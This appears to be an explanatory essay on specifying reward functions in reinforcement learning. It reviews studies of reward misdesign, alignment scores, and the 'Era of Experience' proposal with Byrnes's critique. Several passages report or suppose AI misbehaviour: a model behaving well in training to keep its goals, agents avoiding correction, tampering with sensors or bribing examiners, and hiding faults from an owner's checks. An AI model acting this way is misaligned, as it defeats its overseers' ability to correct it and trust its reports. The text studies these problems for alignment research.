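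In these cases the model treats reward much as Turner does, as something that will change it, but that doesn't make it safe. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers shared. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those goals, like the agent in Everitt and colleagues' grid world that avoided its user to escape correction.

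OpenAI has described similar reasoning in one of its internal models during reinforcement learning. In some cases the model asked for its output to be left out of training or to receive a negative reward. In others it inferred from its own behaviour what its training had rewarded. The model was in effect doing inverse reinforcement learning on itself, and the same ambiguity applies. A habit of giving cautious answers might come from rewards for caution, from rewards for something that usually went with caution, or from text the model was trained on before it received any reward.

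## What each view asks of the person who specifies reward

A designer starts from what they want and has to write down something that will lead to the right behaviour, whereas a model that infers what its training rewarded works back from behaviour to a reward. What the designer has to write depends on how the system treats reward.

| How the system treats reward | What the designer supplies | Where mistakes can still enter |
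|---|---|---|
| Given | A complete function and a discount rate | Situations the designer didn't foresee |
| Constructed | The features the learner reads and a rule for scoring them | Features that don't track what matters |
| Inferred | A prior over objectives, an error model and a source of evidence | False assumptions about how people and sensors err |
| Only an update to the network | A score, a starting network and the training situations | Behaviour in situations unlike those in training |

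A reward function given to the learner has to cover everything that matters, because whatever the designer leaves out counts for nothing. The discount rate is also important. Knox's 2024 lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the example of a car that makes ten decisions per second with a discount rate of 0.99. A reward 23 seconds away counts for a tenth of its full value, and one 46 seconds away for a hundredth. A crash a minute ahead would hardly affect the car's choices, even if the penalty seemed large.

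If the learner constructs its reward, better features can keep the rule simple. "10 minus the dust the robot believes is there" is about as short as "10 minus the reading", and it removes the benefit of the cloth. But the rule's inputs become harder to get right, because the robot needs accurate beliefs and the program has to read them correctly. If the learner is limited, the best rule may also differ from the designer's goal, as it did for the simulated bird.

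If the robot infers its objective, the designer has to describe how the evidence can mislead instead of writing a final reward function, and the robot can't learn all of that from the same evidence. Even a written reward function is treated as evidence, as in inverse reward design.

If reward only updates the network, the score is one of several influences on what the network learns. With inoculation prompting, changing a line in a model's instructions changed what it learned from the same rewards. The designer therefore has to choose the tasks and instructions as carefully as the score. Even then, nobody can yet calculate how the resulting network will generalise.

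### How experts write rewards

Most designers write a reward function as if reward were given, train an agent, watch what it does and change the numbers. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

They then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to train an agent on a small grid. The agent had to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. Food was in one corner and water in another. The agent couldn't eat while thirsty, and at every step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Here is one participant's attempt next to a function that simply measures success:

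| State | Participant's reward | Reward that measures success |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 | 0 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 | 0 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The participant had ranked the four states by how good they seemed, which would be reasonable if the agent were choosing a state once. But the agent adds up its rewards over time. It can earn 0.3 repeatedly by staying at the water and drinking. If it goes to eat, it will soon become thirsty and lose 1 at almost every step of the walk back, so the best policy under this function is to drink forever.

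Most participants (83%) said in some form that they ranked states in this way. Just over half (53%) submitted a reward function whose best policy failed in at least one arrangement of food and water. Almost all (97%) added hints to the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the measure of success alone.

A second problem with trial and error is that a designer who adjusts a reward until one agent behaves well may be fitting it to that agent's algorithm and settings. When Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well they worked with Q-learning, the ranking at a discount rate of 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking at 0.8 (the rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings). One participant tried a function that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm, then submitted another that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

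This was a single toy task, and an hour is a short time. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, since the reward functions were plainly imperfect reports of what people wanted. But the errors weren't random, and a robot that assumed they were might conclude from the table that the participant liked drinking.

Published work has similar faults. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. They compared a trip in which the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions they could test gave the crash a higher total reward.

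Knox's slides include one of the seven functions. At each step, it adds up to 1 for speed, with the full amount at 80 km/h. It also adds 0.5 for overtaking and subtracts 0.25 for changing lanes and 10 for a collision, so eleven steps at 80 km/h outweigh a crash. One of the two functions that passed the test adds 1 for getting through an intersection and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 per step. Ignoring the small time penalty, it ranks driving above staying parked if the car gets through more than ten times for every crash.

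Knox and colleagues turned each function's tolerance for crashes into a distance driven per collision. None of the nine required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, and the strictest would have accepted 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

A designer might choose a small penalty because a large one can teach a beginner never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the true penalty in the task's reward function and adding a separate, temporary term that softens it early in training. That would keep the goal apart from the teaching method. Of the 19 papers, 13 mixed the two by rewarding habits such as staying near the centre of the lane, which is usually good driving but not when a pedestrian steps out.

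### Checking a reward before training

Comparing trips in this way can show that a function is wrong before anyone trains an agent. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison into a score, the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. A person ranks some trajectories, and the reward function ranks the same ones by their returns. If $P$ pairs come out in the same order and $Q$ in the opposite order, with no ties, the score is

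$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

It runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for full agreement. Adding hints by potential-based shaping doesn't change it, provided the trajectories start the same way.

For the household robot, the owner could compare three plans:

| Plan | Return from the sensor | Return if reward followed the real dust |
|---|---|---|
| Always tidy | 88.78 | 88.78 |
| Tidy once, then cover the sensor | 94 | 40 |
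| Cover the sensor at once | 100 | 20 |

The owner would rank the plans in the order listed, but the sensor's returns give the reverse order. All three pairs disagree, so the score is −1. The test works only because somebody thought to include the cloth.

A reward function can also score fairly high despite a serious fault. In Muslimani and colleagues' driving example, a successful trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes one time in ten averages 4, so the function ranks it above a parked car, while most people would rank it below. The function matches their preferences on the other five pairs, so it scores 0.67.

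The score seems to help designers. In one study, 11 practitioners choosing between two reward functions picked the better one 65% of the time without the score and 93% with it. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then gave 11 practitioners a harder job, setting eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. The resulting agents landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the score and 20% otherwise. The two groups had only six and five people, so the size of that difference is very uncertain. Designers who saw the score still changed their weights 44 times on average, so the researchers also developed a way to train a reward model directly on a person's comparisons.

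The number of comparisons also matters. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that the coefficient reliably predicted preferences between trained racing agents only when the dataset was large enough, and concluded that the coefficient had probably contributed little to the project's results.

### Letting a model do the scoring

A designer can also describe the goal in words and have a language model write the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, found that this often fails even with a very detailed description. In their own method, two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first agree on a few measurable features. For pandemic policy, these might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. A program then generates pairs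 of outcomes, collects judgments about which is better, and fits weights to those judgments.

In one version of an insulin-dosing task, a reward function that the model wrote from a detailed description scored 0.21 on the alignment coefficient. When the model used the same description to judge pairs of outcomes, the resulting function scored 0.84. Judging pairs did worse than direct writing in one traffic task, but overall the model was better at comparing outcomes than at writing a formula for them. No people took part in these tests, and people may find it hard to judge invented outcomes that could never happen.

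*Intent‑Based Reward Inference for Value‑Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2025) introduced InfeRL, which also starts from a goal in words. A vision–language model compares the agent's behaviour with the goal, and the agent learns from the resulting reward. On standard simulated tasks, agents trained with InfeRL performed nearly as well as agents trained on the tasks' own rewards. A verbal instruction alone was also enough for InfeRL to teach an agent behaviours such as rotating.

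Although this is called "inferring" the reward, it is closer to constructed reward than to the evidential reading, because it means computing a score for a stated goal. An evidential agent would also allow that the score might be wrong. The owner of a household robot could replace the dust formula with "keep the room clean", but would then depend on what the model can detect and how it interprets "clean", so dust under the rug might score as highly as dust in the bin.

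Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can have low test error and still produce a policy with high regret. This happens mainly because policy training takes the agent into situations that were rare in the data used to learn the reward.

### The "Era of Experience" proposal

David Silver and Richard Sutton's 2025 preprint, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, proposes a reward function that keeps changing as the agent works. The reward would come from *grounded signals*, which are measurable facts such as heart rate, profit, energy use or exam results. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with its user and its environment and output a single number. For a user who wants to get fitter, that number might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would also say how satisfied they were,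 and this feedback would adjust the network, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a great deal of learning.

The proposal combines constructed and inferred reward in separate parts of the system. The reward network learns what the user wants from feedback, and the agent maximises the network's output. The agent need not treat that output as evidence of what the user wants.

Steven Byrnes also expects future agents to learn largely from experience, but argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that this plan would not make them safe. An agent could raise the user's step count by attaching their tracker to a paint shaker, or raise their Spanish exam score by bribing whoever runs the exam. Silver has suggested that an agent making too many paperclips would change its behavior once people showed distress. Byrnes replies that if signs of distress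 affect the reward, the agent can also increase its reward by altering the people or the way the system measures their distress.

Byrnes argues that adjusting the network doesn't solve this, because adjustment only selects from a fixed family of functions. Suppose the network can weight 100 different signals. If every possible weighting would give a very capable agent dangerous incentives, no method of choosing a weighting can avoid them.

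The conclusion follows from the premise, but Byrnes supports the premise with examples, not a proof. The examples also assume an agent that aims at its reward and can overpower or deceive its users. With weaker agents, feedback can work much as Silver hopes, and Byrnes accepts that engineers now fix bad behaviour by switching an agent off, changing its reward and trying again. The dispute is about what happens when an agent can foresee that correction and plan around it.

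In Everitt and colleagues' grid world, whether an agent tampered with its reward function, avoided correction or did neither depended on how it judged future changes to that function. This suggests that Silver and Sutton would need to specify how the agent evaluates such changes, as well as how users make them. Byrnes considers limiting the agent to short-term rewards, such as fitness over the next hour. That would weaken the agent's motive to interfere, but also give up the long-term planning that makes their proposal attractive.

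### Reward function design as a field

Few researchers have had to face these problems. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, notes that most work uses standard benchmarks with ready-made reward functions. Knox and colleagues counted only four paragraphs in Sutton and Barto's textbook on designing a reward when no measure of performance is available, and Knox states in a set of slides that the field has no best practices yet.

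In December 2025 Byrnes called for a field devoted to reward function design. Its central question would be which reward functions, if any, lead to capable agents that aren't ruthless. Byrnes takes human social instincts as evidence that such functions exist. This question differs from the problem Booth and Knox study, because a driving reward may rank every ordinary trip correctly and still give a far more capable agent a reason to deceive its owner.

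*Reward Function Design*, published alongside the call, defines a *behaviorist* reward as one that depends only on what an agent visibly does and on the state of the world. Byrnes argues that under such a reward, a penalty for lying works like a penalty for getting caught. If the household robot's owner checks only in the evening, and penalises the robot when the cloth is on the sensor, the robot can learn to remove the cloth in the afternoon.

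A non-behaviorist reward also depends on what happens inside the agent. Suppose people innately fear the sight of a large spider. If only seeing one produced the penalty, they could learn to feel safe by closing their eyes. Byrnes proposes that the brain generalises before it computes the reward, so believing a spider is near also produces a penalty. The household robot's cloth is much like closed eyes, and Hibbard's reward based on the robot's beliefs works for the same reason. Byrnes's account of the brain is still a hypothesis.

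Byrnes also describes a dilemma about when to stop training. Continued training fits an agent's desires more closely to the reward function, including its errors. If the designer stops early, the agent may never learn to exploit those errors, but its desires in new situations will depend on how it happens to generalise. Byrnes offers no solution, and doubts that switching off all learning at a fixed time would work.

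### Four versions of the household robot

The owner of the household robot could try each approach in turn.

| Version | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Given: seal the sensor in a box and charge 10 for each broken vase | Covering the sensor, breaking vases | Damage to anything else the owner forgot |
| Constructed: pay 10 minus the dust the robot believes is there | Any gain from covering the sensor | Broken vases, mistaken beliefs about dust |
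| Inferred: keep several hypotheses about the owner's wishes, with a model of what cloths do to sensors | Covering the sensor in place of tidying; breaking vases, if the robot plans cautiously or asks | Sensor faults and human mistakes that the model omits |
| Only an update: train in varied rooms and stop the robot whenever it reaches for a cloth | A learned habit of covering the sensor | Rooms unlike those in training |

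The sealed box is the simplest of these repairs, and it may be enough for a robot this limited. It fixes a known fault, and the owner has to find the next one the same way. The belief-based reward covers more cases because it also removes the benefit of turning the sensor to the wall or unplugging it, as long as the robot knows what it has done. But if a visitor covers the sensor without the robot noticing, the robot will believe the room is clean and stop working.

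The inferring robot can account for the visitor covering the sensor only if somebody tells it how often visitors do that. It also still has a small incentive to tidy first and then cover the sensor if it gives any weight to the possibility that the owner wants a good reading.

The version that relies on training alone is the hardest to judge, because a network already trained on text about sensors and rewards might work out how to tamper with its reward without ever having tried it. Observing the network in a few well-supervised rooms would not reveal this.

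The approaches differ more if the owner makes a different mistake and rewards each drop in dust, which lets the robot earn reward by spilling dust and cleaning it up. Neither the box nor a reward based on the robot's beliefs helps, because the sensor and the beliefs are both accurate. The owner who treats reward as given has to notice the fault and reward a clean room instead. The inferring robot could avoid spilling dust without a new reward function if its hypotheses include an owner who wants a clean room and its training rooms had no dust to spill. In those rooms, such an owner might well have written the same rule. If reward only updates the robot, whether it learns to spill dust depends on whether it ever spilled some during training and was rewarded for cleaning it up.
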